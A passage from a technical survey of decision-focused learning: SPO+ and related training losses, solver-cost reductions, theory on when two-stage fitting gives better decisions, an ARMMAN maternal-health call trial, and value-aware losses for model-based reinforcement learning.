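For the prediction (1, 1.05), $2\hat c-c$ is (1, 1.2), which favours the first road, so the formula gives (−2, 2). Moving the prediction in the opposite direction with a step size of 0.02 changes it to (1.04, 1.01). The decision is now right, but the gap between the two values is still too small. A further step gives (1.08, 0.97), where the loss is zero and training stops.

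Minimising SPO+ also minimises the SPO loss if the predictor can be any function and the distribution of costs is known, continuous and symmetric about its mean. *Risk Bounds and Calibration for a Smart Predict-then-Optimize Method* (Heyuan Liu and Grigas, 2021) adds bounds showing that a predictor with nearly the lowest expected SPO+ loss also has nearly the lowest expected SPO loss.

The symmetry condition matters, because travel times are often skewed by occasional jams. Suppose one road always costs 1 and the other costs 0.8 on 70% of days and 2 on the rest. The second road costs 1.16 on average, so the first is better. But the expected SPO+ loss is

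$$0.7\max(0,\,0.2-2\hat g)+0.3\max(0,\,1+2\hat g),$$

which is lowest at $\hat g=0.1$, a prediction that favours the second road. With two roads, SPO+ picks the one that is cheaper more often, not the one that is cheaper on average. Least squares would get this case right.

Least squares also leads to the best decisions when the predictor is unrestricted, so the case for SPO+ depends on predictors that can't fit the truth. The evidence that SPO+ does better with such predictors is experimental. In Elmachtoub and Grigas's shortest-path tests, its advantage generally grew as the linear model described the data less well. When the true relation was highly nonlinear, a linear model trained with SPO+ even beat a random forest, a much more flexible predictor that averages many decision trees.

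### Differentiating through the optimiser

Another approach keeps the decision loss and makes the solver's output change smoothly. By the chain rule, the slope of a loss $L$ with respect to the model's parameters $\theta$ is

$$\frac{dL}{d\theta}=\frac{dL}{dw^*}\,\frac{dw^*}{d\hat c}\,\frac{d\hat c}{d\theta}.$$

Standard software computes the outer two factors. The middle one says how the optimal decision responds to a small change in the predicted costs. If the objective $f(\hat c,w)$ is smooth and there are no constraints, its slope in $w$ is zero at the optimum. When $\hat c$ changes, $w$ has to change just enough to keep that slope at zero, which gives

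$$\frac{dw^*}{d\hat c}=-\frac{f_{cw}}{f_{ww}},$$

where the subscripts mark second derivatives. Constraints add further equations that hold at the optimum, known as the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions. Differentiating all of them produces a system of linear equations to solve for the response.

Donti, Amos and Kolter used this in 2017 for planning under uncertainty, such as scheduling power stations when the model predicts the mean and variance of demand. They approximated the planning problem near its solution with a problem that has a quadratic objective, then differentiated through the approximation.

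For a linear problem the response is still zero, since the solution stays at its corner. Wilder, Dilkina and Tambe (2019) therefore add a quadratic penalty during training and remove it afterwards. With costs to minimise, the smoothed problem is

$$\min_{w\in S}\ \hat c^\top w+\mu\|w\|^2.$$

The penalty rewards splitting traffic between the roads. For the two-road example, the share sent down the second road is

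$$p=\frac12+\frac{\hat c_1-\hat c_2}{4\mu},$$

cut off at 0 and 1. With $\mu=0.1$, the prediction (1, 1.05) sends 37.5% of traffic down the second road. Lowering that road's predicted cost by 0.01 raises the share to 40% and saves 0.0025 per trip, so training has a direction to follow.

The slope vanishes again if the predicted gap exceeds $2\mu$, which is 0.2 here. A prediction of (1, 1.3) sends everyone down the wrong road, and training does not correct it. A larger $\mu$ would fix that, but it would make the smoothed problem less like the real one.

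Some problems require whole-number decisions, such as which items to pack. For these, Wilder and colleagues first let the solver choose fractions during training, such as half an item, and then smooth the result as before.

### Smoothing by perturbation

Random noise can serve the same purpose as the penalty. Berthet, Blondel and colleagues (2020) add noise to the predicted costs many times, solve each version, and average the decisions. Each decision jumps as the prediction changes, but the average varies smoothly. If the noise in the cost gap between the two roads is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1, the prediction (1, 1.05) leads to the second road in 31% of the draws, and that share rises steadily as the second road's predicted cost falls.

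The slope never quite reaches zero, unlike with the quadratic penalty. But when there is little noise, an estimate from a limited number of draws becomes erratic. Each draw also requires another call to the solver.

Pogančić, Paulus and colleagues (2020) call the solver only twice, once at $\hat c$ and again after shifting $\hat c$ by $\delta$ times the slope of the loss with respect to the decision. In the two-road example that slope is the list of true costs, so with $\delta=1$ the shifted prediction is (2, 1.95) and the solver switches to the second road. The change in the decision, (−1, 1), serves as the gradient estimate, so training raises the first road's predicted cost and lowers the second's. If $\delta$ is below 0.5, the solver doesn't switch and the estimate is zero.

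Both methods treat the solver as a black box, so a company can keep using its specialised planning software. Differentiating the optimality conditions, by contrast, requires access to the problem's equations.

### When one number is enough

All these methods predict a single number for each uncertain quantity. For linear costs that loses nothing, because

$$\mathbb E[c^\top w]=\mathbb E[c]^\top w.$$

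A driver who wants the route with the lowest average cost needs to know only the average cost of each road, not how much the costs vary or whether they vary together.

The newsvendor problem needs a different number. A seller orders $w$ newspapers before knowing the demand $D$. Suppose each copy costs 1 and each missed sale costs 4. The expected cost is $w+4\,\mathbb E[\max(D-w,0)]$, and ordering one more copy pays as long as demand exceeds the order with a probability above 1/4. The best order is therefore the 75% quantile, the level that demand stays below three times out of four. In general, Liu gives the best order as

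$$w^*=F^{-1}\left(\frac{p-k}{p}\right),$$

where $k$ is the cost of a copy, $p$ the cost of a missed sale and $F$ the cumulative distribution of demand. If demand is spread evenly between 0 and 200, ordering the mean of 100 costs 200 on average, while ordering 150 costs 175.

Training on the decision is easy in this case because the predicted number is the order itself. The realised cost has a slope of −3 when demand exceeds the order and +1 when it doesn't, so it has no flat regions. A model trained on this cost learns the quantile of demand that minimises expected cost.

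Sometimes no single-number forecast leads to the best decision. Suppose electricity demand is 50 units on half of all days and 100 on the others. One kind of power plant costs 3 a day per unit to build and nothing to run. Another costs 1 a day per unit to build and 3 per unit on each day it runs. The first kind is cheaper for the 50 units needed every day (3 against 4), and the second is cheaper for the 50 needed half the time (2.5 against 3), so the best mix costs 275 a day. But a planner who receives a single demand figure treats every unit as running every day and builds only the first kind, whatever the figure is. Building the 100 units needed to meet peak demand then costs 300 a day.

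Liu reports that Er and Liu found such counterexamples for stocking several products at once, and recommends estimating the whole conditional distribution for these problems. Decision-focused learning can still fit that distribution, but evaluating each decision then requires averaging over many possible outcomes.

When predictions appear in the constraints, a plan may also turn out to be impossible. If a van holds 10 crates and two customers want 6 and 5, a prediction of 5 and 4 produces a plan that the van can't carry out. If they want 5 and 4, a prediction of 6 and 5 rules out a good plan. *Feasibility-Aware Decision-Focused Learning for Predicting Parameters in the Constraints* (Mandi, Berden and colleagues, 2025) uses a separate loss for each error. One penalises predictions that make an impossible plan look possible, and the other penalises those that exclude the plan that is actually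 best. The user sets the balance between them. The paper reports that, for a single setting of this balance, the method matched or beat earlier ones on both feasibility and cost.

### A common set of tests

Early papers tested their methods on different problems, which made comparison hard. Mandi, Kotary and colleagues assembled seven public tasks and ran eleven methods on them.

| Task | What the model predicts | Predictor |
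|---|---|---|
| Shortest path on a 5-by-5 grid | Cost of each of 40 road sections | Linear |
| Investment portfolio with a cap on risk | Return on each asset | Linear |
| Shortest path across a Warcraft game map | Cost of each tile, from a picture | Convolutional network |
| Scheduling jobs on machines | Energy prices | Linear |
| Knapsack (packing under a weight limit) | Value of each item | Linear |
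| Matching pairs under diversity rules | Value of each match | Multi-layer network |
| Choosing a subset of items | Value of each item | Linear |

The grid task has 1,000 training cases and 10,000 test cases. Five features determine each road's cost through a polynomial of degree 1, 2, 4, 6 or 8, and random noise then changes the cost by up to 50% either way. The linear predictor has the right form at degree 1 but is badly wrong at degree 8. For example, if the quantity raised to a power ranges from 2 to 4, costs before noise range from 3 to 5 at degree 1 and from 257 to 65,537 at degree 8.

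Mandi, Kotary and colleagues chose simple predictors to test how well decision-focused methods work when predictions can't be accurate. Their benchmark is therefore more useful for comparing these methods with one another than for judging whether a more flexible predictor would make them unnecessary.

### The cost of calling the solver

Least squares never calls the solver during training, whereas most decision-focused methods call it for every example on every pass through the data. With 1,000 examples, 100 passes and a problem that takes one second to solve, the solver would run for about 28 hours. Averaging over ten random perturbations would take more than eleven days. The Warcraft and grid problems solve quickly, but scheduling, packing and matching problems can take far longer because they require whole-number decisions.

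One way to reduce computation is to solve an easier version of the problem during training. Mandi and colleagues found in 2020 that SPO+ did about as well when they dropped the whole-number requirement, and that both versions beat two-stage training. The result may not hold for problems where the easier version has a very different solution.

Another approach is to store solutions. Mulamba, Mandi and colleagues (2021) keep a pool of feasible decisions and train the model to rank the truly best one above the others in the pool. To enlarge the pool, they call the solver for a random share of new predictions. A share of 5% was often enough, which would cut the 28 hours to about an hour and a half. Researchers working on ship inspections used a similar loss because their problem was too large for SPO+.

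A learned surrogate loss goes further by approximating the decision loss with a function that is cheap to compute. Shah, Wang and colleagues (2022) build one for each training example:

1. They sample many possible predictions near the true costs.
2. They call the solver on each and record the decision loss.
3. They fit a simple convex function, such as a weighted squared error, to those losses.
4. They train the predictor on the fitted functions, without calling the solver again.

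The convex shape makes training easy but can't match every decision loss, however many samples there are. In *Scalable Decision Focused Learning via Online Trainable Surrogates*, Signorelli and Lombardi (2025) instead fit a Gaussian process, a flexible curve with an uncertainty estimate, to a smoothed version of the loss. Training follows the curve's slope unless the uncertainty at a new prediction is high, in which case the program perturbs the prediction, calls the real solver and adds the result to the curve's data.

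This approach needed just over a tenth as many solver calls as perturbation alone and led to similar decisions in three of four tests. On a larger covering problem, which involves choosing among 1,000 sets of items to meet demand, training finished in 818 seconds with an average regret of 1.51. Perturbation alone reached the 900-second limit with a regret of 3.54.

Reducing solver calls can increase regret. When Signorelli and Lombardi skipped the initial sampling, so that training relied more on the real solver, solver calls rose about two and a half times and regret roughly halved in two of the four tests. SPO+ clearly beat every other method where its assumptions held, and Signorelli and Lombardi recommend the more general surrogates only where SPO+ doesn't apply.

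Sequential decisions add to the computation. Differentiating through a plan with 100 states and 10 possible actions in each normally means solving a system of 1,000 equations. In *Decision-Focused Learning in MDPs*, Zhao, Karunakaram and colleagues (2026) describe a plan by how often it visits each state and takes each action. This makes the optimal plan the solution of a linear problem and reduces the system to 100 equations, one for each state. They also group similar states to shrink the system further, and report lower regret than the older method with much less computation.

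### Training without a solver

Some recent methods use only solutions computed before training. CaVE, by Tang and Khalil, moves each prediction towards the cone of predictions for which the truly best decision is optimal. LAVA, by Berden and colleagues, compares the best decision with the neighbouring corners of the feasible region. Both methods require solving the problem in each training example once to find its best decision.

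Wan and Liu (2026), in *A Solver-Free Training Method for Predict-then-Optimize*, remove even that requirement. Their loss, WISE, rests on two properties of every linear problem: only the direction of the predicted cost list affects the decision, and doubling all the true costs doubles the loss from a wrong decision. They rescale each true cost list to length 1, take the squared error, and weight it by the original length:

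$$\ell_{\mathrm{WISE}}(\hat c,c)=\|c\|\left\|\hat c-\frac{c}{\|c\|}\right\|^2.$$

With an unrestricted predictor and unlimited data, the minimiser points in the same direction as the average costs, so it leads to the best decisions.

On the 5-by-5 grid, training with WISE was 4 to 100 times faster than with the decision-focused methods it was compared with. Its decisions were better than theirs when the linear predictor was nearly right and competitive when the predictor was badly wrong. WISE also did clearly better than the alternatives on a packing problem with 16 items and two capacity limits when training data were scarce.

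However, WISE doesn't account for which decisions are feasible, so it can't distinguish errors that would change the decision from those that wouldn't. The table compares the losses on the two-road example, with the predictions rescaled to length 1 for WISE.

| Prediction | Squared error | SPO loss | SPO+ | WISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1.05) | 0.0225 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.008 |
| (5, 1) | 16.01 | 0 | 0 | 0.377 |

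Like squared error, WISE ranks the prediction that leads to the wrong decision above the other, but it weights examples differently. For a given error in direction, squared error grows with the square of the costs, while WISE grows in proportion to them, as the decision loss does. That probably helps on tests like the grid, where a few examples with very large costs would otherwise dominate the fit.

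## When fitting the distribution first gives better decisions

WISE beat decision-focused losses when the linear predictor was nearly right, and statistical theory predicts results like this. If the model class contains the true distribution and there is enough data, maximum likelihood generally leads to better decisions than training directly on the decision loss.

### Two newspapers

The theory compares three procedures. Two-stage training and decision-focused learning both fit a model and take the action that is best under it. Sample average approximation uses no model and simply picks the action that would have been cheapest on past data:

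$$\hat w=\arg\min_w\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n c(w,z_i).$$

Suppose the newspaper seller now stocks two papers. Each copy still costs 1 and each missed sale 4, so the best order is still the 75% quantile of demand. Daily demand for each paper is independent and exponentially distributed with a mean of 100, so the chance that it exceeds $d$ is $e^{-d/100}$, and the best order is $100\ln 4$, or about 139 copies of each. The seller correctly models both demands as exponential with the same unknown mean $\theta$, which gives an order of $1.386\,\theta$ copies of each.

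The table gives the approximate expected regret per day after 100 days of records, for both papers together. The best possible cost is about 477 a day, so all three procedures do well.

| Procedure | What the seller orders | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| Two-stage | 1.386 times the average of all 200 demands | 0.96 |
| Decision-focused | The 75% quantile of all 200 demands | 1.5 |
| No model | The 75% quantile of each paper's own 100 demands | 3.0 |

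Decision-focused learning does worse than two-stage training because it counts demands of 20 and 120 alike as below the order, although they are very different evidence about the mean. The seller without a model also ignores that the two papers have the same demand.

Elmachtoub and colleagues prove that this order holds generally in well-specified classes. As the data grow, $n$ times the regret of each procedure settles into a limiting distribution $\mathbb G$, with

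$$\mathbb G^{\text{two-stage}}\ \preceq\ \mathbb G^{\text{decision-focused}}\ \preceq\ \mathbb G^{\text{no model}}.$$

Here $X\preceq Y$ means that $X$ is no more likely than $Y$ to exceed any given level. The regret from two-stage training is therefore no higher on average and no more likely to be large.

The reason is that expected cost is flat at the best action, so regret is approximately a quadratic function of the error in the parameters:

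$$R\approx\tfrac12(\hat\theta-\theta_0)^\top H(\hat\theta-\theta_0),$$

where $H$ is the curvature of the expected cost. The curvature is the same for both ways of fitting the model, so only the spread of the estimates matters. By the Cramér–Rao bound, a classic result in statistics, maximum likelihood has the smallest possible spread in large samples. The procedure without a model has more room for error because it also considers actions that no member of the class would recommend, such as different orders for the two papers. With only one paper, every order corresponds to some $\theta$, and decision-focused learning and the procedure without a model give the same answer.

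The theorem assumes smooth expected costs and a unique best setting of the parameters, so it doesn't directly cover large neural networks, in which many settings of the weights lead to the same decisions. When decisions don't depend on features, its assumptions also imply that the model has no more parameters than decision variables. Elmachtoub and colleagues found similar orderings in smaller samples when they simulated stocking and investment problems.

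Features cause a different problem for the procedure without a model. If every past case had different features, a rule could assign each one the action that turned out best and do anything in new cases. The procedure therefore has to choose from a restricted set of rules, so for problems with features Elmachtoub and colleagues compare only the two ways of fitting a model.

The ranking of the methods reverses if the model is wrong. Suppose demand for each paper is actually spread evenly between 0 and 200. The mean is still 100, so two-stage training leads to an order of about 139, although the best order is now 150. The regret of two-stage training approaches 2.6 a day for the two papers combined. Decision-focused learning chooses a false mean of about 108, which leads to the right order. If demand also differed between the two papers, no shared mean would give the right order for both, and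 only the seller without a model would have regret that goes to zero.

Even a wrong model can be useful when data are scarce. With the evenly spread demand, two-stage training beats ordering without a model until the seller has about a month of records.

### Linear costs and near-ties

In the newspaper example with exponential demand, each procedure's regret shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, so the best procedure's regret is smaller only by a constant factor. In *Fast Rates for Contextual Linear Optimization*, Hu, Kallus and Mao (2020) found a bigger difference for problems with linear costs, such as choosing a route, where regret can shrink at a faster rate with two-stage training.

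Their simplest example has a feature $x$ spread evenly from −1 to 1. The decision is also a number from −1 to 1, and its loss is that number times a random amount that averages $x$. The best decision is 1 when $x$ is negative and −1 when it is positive. The predictor is a line with the correct slope, and training only has to find where it crosses zero. If the estimated crossing is off by $h$, the average regret is $h^2/2$.

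Least squares locates the crossing to within about $1/\sqrt n$, so its regret shrinks as $1/n$. Decision-focused learning locates it less precisely, because moving the crossing by $h$ changes the decision only in the roughly $nh/2$ cases between the old crossing and the new one. The total effect on their expected cost grows as $nh^2$, while the noise in their total cost grows as $\sqrt{nh}$. The effect exceeds the noise only when $h$ is larger than about $n^{-1/3}$, so the regret of decision-focused learning shrinks as $n^{-2/3}$.

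In simulations with 32 to 2,048 observations, the measured exponents relating regret to the number of observations were −1.02 for least squares and −0.669 for decision-focused learning. So eight times as much data cuts regret to about an eighth with least squares, but only to about a quarter with decision-focused learning.

Least squares gains this advantage by using observations far from the crossing, but these help locate the crossing only if a line is the right model. In the two-road example, no line could fit the costs, and the distant observations moved the estimated crossing to the wrong place.

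The general result depends on how often two decisions are nearly tied. Let $\Delta(x)$ be the difference in expected cost between the best decision and the best corner of the feasible region that isn't optimal. Hu and colleagues assume that

$$P\left(0<\Delta(X)\le\delta\right)\ \le\ \left(\frac{\gamma\delta}{B}\right)^{\alpha}\quad\text{for every }\delta>0,$$

where $B$ bounds the size of the decisions and $\gamma$ is a constant. A larger $\alpha$ means that near-ties are rarer. The example has $\alpha=1$, as do many problems in which expected costs are linear in the features.

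Near-ties matter because predictions that are off by about $\epsilon$ lead to a wrong decision only when the gap between the alternatives is at most roughly $\epsilon$. The chosen decision is then worse than the best one by at most roughly $\epsilon$. Regret is therefore about $\epsilon$ times the chance of a gap that small, or $\epsilon^{1+\alpha}$. A correctly specified regression typically has $\epsilon$ near $1/\sqrt n$, which gives the rates for two-stage training below. The table ignores logarithmic factors.

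| Near-ties | Two-stage | Decision-focused |
|---|---|---|
| No restriction ($\alpha=0$) | $n^{-1/2}$ | $n^{-1/2}$ |
| $\alpha=1$ | $n^{-1}$ | $n^{-2/3}$ |
| $\alpha=2$ | $n^{-3/2}$ | $n^{-3/4}$ |
| General | $n^{-(1+\alpha)/2}$ | $n^{-(1+\alpha)/(2+\alpha)}$ |

With no restriction on near-ties, the worst case is equally bad for both methods, so earlier theory, which looked only at worst cases over all problems, found no difference between them. Hu and colleagues argue that any particular problem has some limit on its near-ties, so the lower rows describe what happens in practice. They also prove that the decision-focused rate is essentially the best any method can guarantee when the only assumption is that the class contains the right decision rule. Two-stage training can beat that rate under the additional assumption that the class contains the right cost predictions.

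Their other experiment compared least squares with SPO+ on a shortest-path problem on a 5-by-5 grid, with 50 to 1,000 training examples. Road costs were degree-5 polynomials of five features.

- With a predictor that included all the right polynomial terms, least squares led to better routes.
- With a plain linear predictor, SPO+ did better, though its regret was still substantial.
- With a kernel method, a flexible kind of regression that can approximate most smooth functions, least squares did almost as well as with the right polynomial terms, and SPO+ did worse.

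The kernel result matters most to the argument for decision-focused learning. Decision-focused training improved the plain linear predictor, but a more flexible predictor trained by least squares was better still. But in Elmachtoub and Grigas's tests, a linear predictor trained with SPO+ beat a random forest, so flexibility alone doesn't guarantee better decisions. Hu and colleagues' comparison may also be a little unfair to SPO+, because training the kernel version took so much computation that they switched to an approximate optimiser above 500 examples.

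Hu and colleagues are more cautious about nonlinear costs, because two-stage training may then have to estimate a whole distribution for every set of features, and learning the decision directly may be easier.

### Between right and wrong models

The reversal theorem describes the limit of unlimited data. In that limit, decision-focused learning would nearly always do better, however small the model's error, because real models are almost never exactly right. But a tiny error hardly matters in a sample of ordinary size.

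The newspaper example shows how the balance shifts. Suppose demand is not quite exponential, so the two-stage order would be off by $b$ copies even with unlimited data. This adds about $0.01b^2$ to the regret for the two papers. Decision-focused learning avoids that error, but its noisier estimates add about $54/n$. It comes out ahead when

$$b>\frac{73}{\sqrt n},$$

which is about 7 copies with 100 days of data and 0.7 copies with 10,000 days.

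Lan, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *The Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Data-Driven Optimization*, turn this kind of comparison into a general theory. They describe misspecification by how far the true distribution lies from the model class and in which direction. To keep the model's error comparable with sampling error, they let the distance shrink as the sample grows. This is a mathematical device, since collecting more data doesn't move the true distribution closer to the model class.

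Sampling error shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$, so the results depend on whether the distance shrinks faster, at the same rate or more slowly. In the table, bias is the systematic error in the decision, and variance is how much the decision changes between samples.

| Model error relative to sampling error | Lowest bias | Lowest variance | Regret, best to worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Much smaller | All negligible | Two-stage | Two-stage, decision-focused, no model |
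| Similar | No model | Two-stage | Depends on the problem |
| Much larger | No model | All negligible | No model, decision-focused, two-stage |

Decision-focused learning falls between the other two procedures in both bias and variance. When the errors from bias and variance are similar in size, any of the three procedures can give the best decisions.

The direction of a departure from the model matters. If the true distribution shifts in a way the model can match by adjusting its parameters, the shift adds almost no bias to the decision. In the newspaper model, for example, $\theta$ can rise with average demand. But a change that moves the 75% quantile and keeps the mean harms two-stage training, because the fitted $\theta$ does not change.

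Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting the Impact of Model Misspecification in Data-Driven Optimization*, keep the true distribution fixed and use two measures. The first, $\delta$, is the extra expected cost of two-stage training over decision-focused learning with unlimited data. For the sellers with evenly spread demand, $\delta$ is the 2.6 a day. The second, $B_0$, is an upper bound on how much the curvature and variability of the log likelihood and of the cost differ between the true distribution and the fitted one. $B_0$ is needed because a wrong model can lead to the right decision with unlimited data and still change how much the estimates scatter around that decision.

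They split regret into a permanent part, a part that shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$ and a part that shrinks as $1/n$. Decision-focused learning is never worse than two-stage training on the first two parts. Two-stage training's order of 139, when 150 is best, lies on a slope of the cost curve, so a random error of a few copies changes the cost noticeably. Decision-focused learning ends up at the lowest point the model can reach, where the curve is flat and small errors hardly change the cost. Errors on the slope lower the cost as often as they raise it, so the $1/\sqrt n$ part makes the regret of two-stage training less predictable but not higher on average.

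The $1/n$ part can favour two-stage training if $B_0$ is small. When $\delta$ is large, decision-focused learning is less likely to have high regret, apart from a sampling error that vanishes as the data grow. Two-stage training does better when the model is exactly right. When the model is slightly wrong, the better method can depend on the level of regret. In that case, decision-focused learning is better at avoiding moderate regrets, but two-stage training can be better at avoiding very large ones.

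Nobody knows $b$, $\delta$ or $B_0$ in advance. Someone choosing between the procedures can compare how well the procedures' decisions turn out on data kept out of training, provided those data show how other decisions would have turned out. A newspaper seller who records demand has such data. For a decision about whom to help, the comparison takes an experiment, because nobody sees what would have happened otherwise.

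### A trial in a maternal health programme

ARMMAN, an Indian non-profit, sends automated voice messages about health to pregnant women and new mothers, about 90% of whom live below the World Bank's poverty line. Around 22% drop out within three months, but a phone call from a health worker can encourage a woman to keep listening. Health workers can call only a small share of the women each week, so ARMMAN has to decide whom to call.

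*Decisions and Deployment* (Verma, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2026) describes the model behind the calls. A woman counts as engaged in a given week if she listens to at least one message for more than 30 seconds. The model uses her registration details, such as age, income and education, to predict four probabilities. These are her chances of being engaged next week if she is engaged or not engaged now, each with and without a call. The model then uses these probabilities to compute her Whittle index, which measures the value of calling her. The index is the smallest imaginary reward for not calling her that would make calling and not calling equally good. Health workers call the women with the highest indices.

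Two-stage training fits the network that predicts these probabilities by maximum likelihood on past records. In *Scalable Decision-Focused Learning in Restless Multi-Armed Bandits*, Wang, Verma and colleagues (2022) developed the decision-focused alternative, which trains the same kind of network to maximise the engagement that calls based on its predictions would have produced, estimated from the same kind of records. To smooth the choice of the women with the highest indices during training, they give each woman a probability of being called.

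*Case Study*, by Verma, Mate and colleagues, reports the field trial of 9,000 women who registered between April and June 2022. The researchers had trained two networks, one decision-focused and one two-stage, on five weeks of records from 19,000 women. They randomly assigned the women in the trial to three groups of 3,000 and checked that the groups had similar backgrounds and initial engagement. The decision-focused network chose whom to call in one group, the two-stage network chose in another, and the control group received no calls. Each treated group got 300 calls a week for six weeks, and the researchers then observed all three groups for four more weeks.

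The fall in engagement is the sum of the differences between each woman's weekly engagement and her engagement at the start. By this measure, the control group lost 1,765 weeks of engagement.

| | Decision-focused | Two-stage |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement drops prevented, relative to control | 560 | 181 |
| Reduction relative to control | 31% | 10% |
| p-value against control | 0.024 | 0.48 |
| Log loss on all women | 0.79 | 0.42 |
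| Log loss on the women most worth calling | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| Share of chosen women who were among those most worth calling | 41% | 22% |

With 1,800 calls in each treated group, decision-focused training prevented one lost week for about every three calls, while two-stage training prevented one for about every ten. The decision-focused model was much worse at predicting women's behaviour overall but slightly better for those most worth calling. One would expect this from a limited model trained on decisions. The last two rows are rough, however, because the researchers used a few weeks of behaviour during the trial to judge who was most worth calling.

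Verma and colleagues later described the 560 as the advantage over the two-stage group, but the original report gives it as the advantage over the control group. The report's regression is consistent with this, with an effect of 0.19 weeks per woman, or about 560 for 3,000 women. The advantage over the two-stage group was 379.

One treated group differed significantly from the control group and the other did not, but this doesn't show that decision-focused training beat two-stage training. *Case Study* reports no direct test between the treated groups on engagement drops. The published effects and p-values imply a standard error of about 0.084 weeks per woman for each comparison with the control group. If the standard error is similar for a comparison between the treated groups, their difference of 0.126 weeks per woman has a p-value of about 0.13. A difference that large would not be very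 surprising if the two methods were equally good.

Verma and colleagues report significant differences between the treated groups in how listening changed around a call. In the two weeks after a call, women in the decision-focused group listened to each message for 17 seconds longer on average than in the two weeks before, compared with 7 seconds longer in the two-stage group. But each model chose which women to call, so random assignment doesn't ensure that the women called in the two groups were comparable. A model that tends to call women when they are listening unusually little would show a larger improvement even if the calls had no effect.

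A lack of data may also have handicapped the two-stage model. ARMMAN had made few calls, so there was little record of how women respond to them, and Verma and colleagues say this hurt the model's predictions. The model is surely misspecified too, because it assumes that next week's engagement depends on this week's but not on earlier weeks'. In theory, decision-focused learning has the advantage if that error is large enough, but the trial didn't vary the amount of data or the quality of the model, so we can't tell from it which of these explains the result.

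An earlier trial is a reason for caution about the size of the difference. *Field Study in Deploying Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (Mate, Madaan and colleagues, 2021) reports a seven-week trial with 23,003 women in the same programme, in which a two-stage policy reduced engagement drops by 32% relative to no calls (p = 0.044). Two-stage training did about as well in that trial as decision-focused training did in the later one. The percentages aren't directly comparable, because the trials differed in their women, periods and numbers of calls, but two-stage results evidently vary a good deal between trials.

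The later trial is good evidence that calls chosen by a decision-focused model can keep women engaged, but only suggestive evidence that the training objective was the reason. Verma and colleagues have since run a larger study with 34,453 women. It compared decision-focused calls with no calls, so it can't show which training method is better.

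## Training environment models to predict value

A phone call to a woman in ARMMAN's programme can change how likely she is to listen over the following weeks, so a model for choosing calls must predict each call's later effects. Reinforcement learning deals with such decisions. An agent that has learned a model of its environment can try out actions in the model before taking them, but planning uses only part of what the model predicts.

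### What planning needs from a model

A state $s$ describes the agent's situation. After action $a$, the agent receives a reward $r(s,a)$ and moves to a next state $s'$ with probability $p(s'\mid s,a)$. The value of a state under a policy $\pi$ is the expected sum of all later rewards, with each reward shrunk by a factor $\gamma$ for every step of delay. The standard way to compute values is the Bellman update,

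$$\mathcal T_\pi[v](s)=\mathbb E\left[r(s,a)+\gamma\,v(s')\right],$$

where the expectation is over the policy's actions and the next states they lead to. It takes a list $v$ of estimated values and replaces each one with the next reward plus the discounted value of the state that follows. Repeating the update from any starting estimates leads to the true values for $\pi$. Using the best action at every step, instead of the policy's action, leads to the values of the best policy.

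Suppose a driver takes a road with a toll of 1. The driver reaches the north car park 70% of the time and the south car park 10% of the time, and both are worth 10. The other 20% of the time the driver gets stuck in a jam, which is worth 0. The expected value of the next state is 8, so with $\gamma=0.9$ taking the road is worth $-1+0.9\times8=6.2$.

An agent that doesn't know $p$ does the same calculation with a learned model $\hat p$. Some agents search through imagined sequences of actions before each move. Others follow Dyna, a design from 1990, and use imagined steps as extra training data for their policy and value estimates. The Bellman update uses the model of the next state only to compute an expected value, which is a single number for each state and action.

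### Objective mismatch

Lambert and colleagues tested how closely an agent's reward follows the likelihood its model assigns to data. They trained 1,000 models of cartpole, a task in which a moving cart has to keep a pole upright, and 2,400 models of half cheetah, in which a simulated two-legged animal has to run. A planner used each model to choose actions, and they averaged the reward over ten trials. They compared the rewards with the likelihood that the models gave to three kinds of data: an expert's runs, the runs of agents that were still learning, and points from the whole range of states and actions. Models that gave the expert's runs a higher likelihood tended to earn more reward, with many exceptions, but there was no clear trend for points from the whole range.

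They also used a search program to alter one cartpole model so that the reward would be as low as possible. The program adjusted the last layer, which holds about 1% of the parameters, with a large penalty if the likelihood fell. The reward dropped from 176 to 98, while the likelihood rose slightly. Plans made with the two models looked alike except for a peak around step 25. Ordinary training doesn't search for bad models, so this experiment shows only that a model with a high likelihood can still lead to a low reward.

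But ordinary training can also make a model less useful for control as its predictions improve. When Lambert and colleagues trained cartpole models on points from the whole range, the reward peaked and then declined while the loss on held-out data was still slowly improving. *Reward Observability and the Limits of Offline Checkpoint Selection* (2026) reports the same pattern in LunarLander, a simulated spacecraft landing, where the reward sometimes collapsed as the model's predictions got better. Earlier versions of that paper claimed that a score could identify the best stage of training without running the agent, but the current version no longer does. According to *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (2026), the same mismatch between prediction quality and performance arises when researchers judge world models by the quality of their images.

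Lambert and colleagues gave less weight to errors far from an expert's path, which raised the reward when data were scarce. However, the method requires knowing a good path beforehand, and models trained only on points very close to that path did badly because the planner sometimes left it.

### A loss based on value

Farahmand, Barreto and Nikovski (2017), in *Value-Aware Loss Function for Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a more general remedy. They called minimising log loss "an overkill", since it ignores both the decision problem and the algorithm that will solve it. Their loss penalises a model for getting the expected value of the next state wrong. If the value function $V$ is known, the penalty for one state and action is

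$$\left|\sum_{s'}\left[p(s'\mid s,a)-\hat p(s'\mid s,a)\right]V(s')\right|^2.$$

The table applies it to the driver's road, with KL divergence in nats.

| Forecast for north, south and jam | Expected next value | Value-aware loss | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| True (70, 10, 20%) | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Car parks swapped (10, 70, 20%) | 8 | 0 | 1.17 |
| Too many jams (60, 10, 30%) | 7 | 1 | 0.027 |

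Swapping the car parks adds nothing to the value-aware loss, because the driver is equally well off in either. It can increase log loss greatly, and without limit. If the true chances were 80% for the north car park and 0 for the south, the swapped forecast would give no probability to the most common outcome, and its log loss would be infinite. The forecast with too many jams has hardly any extra log loss, but it puts the road's value at 5.3 instead of 6.2, so a driver who could take another road worth 6 would wrongly choose it.

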